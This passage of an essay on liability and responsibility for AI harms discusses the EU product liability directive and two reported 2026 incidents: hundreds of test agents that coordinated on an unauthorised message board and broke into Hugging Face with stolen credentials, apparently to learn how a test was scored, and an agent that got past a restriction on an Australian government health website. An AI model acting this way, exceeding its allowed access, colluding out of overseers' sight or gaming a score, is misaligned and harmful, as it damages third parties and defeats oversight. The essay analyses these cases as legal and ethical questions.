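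The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 law on defective products. Like that law, it makes manufacturers liable for the harm these products cause, regardless of fault. According to Inside Privacy, a law blog, the new directive adds AI and other software to the products covered, and psychological harm to the damages victims can claim. The stalked woman might benefit from both changes. However, the directive keeps a version of a long-standing European defence, which excuses manufacturers if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The directive may therefore fail her for much the same reason as the law of negligence.

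The directive applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, so it does not cover either of the year's best-known incidents. Member states also have to write it into their own laws. Baird (2026) found in September that three had done so and twelve more had drafts.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Hilbert describes what appears to be the same incident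 without naming the companies. He reports that the operator had switched off safety filters to measure what the system could do, and that the break-in involved stolen credentials and about 17,600 recorded actions over four and a half days.

Hilbert says the aim was a higher score in the test. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. Both may be right, since learning how a test is scored is a good way to score higher. The messages are better evidence of aims than an explanation written afterwards for a human reader, because other agents could read and act on them. But an agent can want to find out about the scoring without recognizing that the computers it enters belong to someone else or are off limits. To blame it for a break-in, we would need evidence that it knew it was breaking in.

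Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found four days later that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. It then paused some of its training by reward for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the company.

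There seems to be no responsibility gap here. A company that switches off the filters on agents, tests how well they can hack and gives them points for success can foresee that they may hack something they shouldn't. It need not have predicted that hundreds of them would organise on a message board. Whether OpenAI was negligent depends on how good its containment was and what it knew about the weaknesses. If Hugging Face sued in California, OpenAI could not use the agents' autonomy as a defence, but it could dispute what was foreseeable and perhaps argue that Hugging Face should have protected its credentials better.

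### The Australian health files

The agent that got past a restriction on an Australian government health website in June did much less damage, and there is no evidence that it reached patient records. OpenAI's statement that its models had been "trying" to obtain answers may well be true, but it only describes the agent's goal. To give the kind of answer Baum and colleagues have in mind, OpenAI would have to explain why it gave an agent access to the internet with whatever precautions it had taken, and say whether those were good enough.

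This kind of harm was foreseeable too. If a company rewards agents for finding information and doesn't penalise them for how they find it, it should expect some of them to get past barriers. The prime minister's complaint, however, was about how long OpenAI took to tell the Australian government. Only people at the company could have decided when to report the incident, so they should answer for the delay, whether or not machines can be responsible for what they do. A lawsuit wouldn't add much, because no patient records were involved and there may be little loss to compensate. An honest explanation is most of what Australians could reasonably ask for.

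### If the agents were responsible as well

If AI agents are not responsible for anything, then investigators and politicians were right to question OpenAI, which chose the training, ran the agents, and can change how it does both. Making such companies pay for harm gives them a reason to prevent it, and compensates victims without anyone having to decide whether an agent has beliefs. This requires authorities strong enough to make the companies pay. The Irish Times (2023) reports that Matthias has come to think that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

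Even if the agents were responsible, it would still be right to hold the company liable. When a delivery driver carelessly knocks someone down, the law can make his employer pay, and people still blame the driver. Baum and colleagues write that responsibility is not a pie, so a larger share for one party need not leave less for another. AB 316 is consistent with this because it stops a company from using the machine's choice as a defence in court, but leaves open whether the machine made a choice it could be blamed for.

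However, the response to the break-in would then have been incomplete, because containing the agents and pausing the training of new models does not distinguish between agents by what they did or why. About 500 of the agents did not join the attack. If some of them understood that it was wrong and refused, they would deserve credit. Some of those that joined might have had an excuse, such as a false message from another agent that the target was part of the test. An investigator can read an agent's messages as an engineer reads a flight recorder, to find out what happened and prevent it from happening again. To treat the agent as answerable, she would have to present the complaint to it and let a good reply affect what happened to it next.
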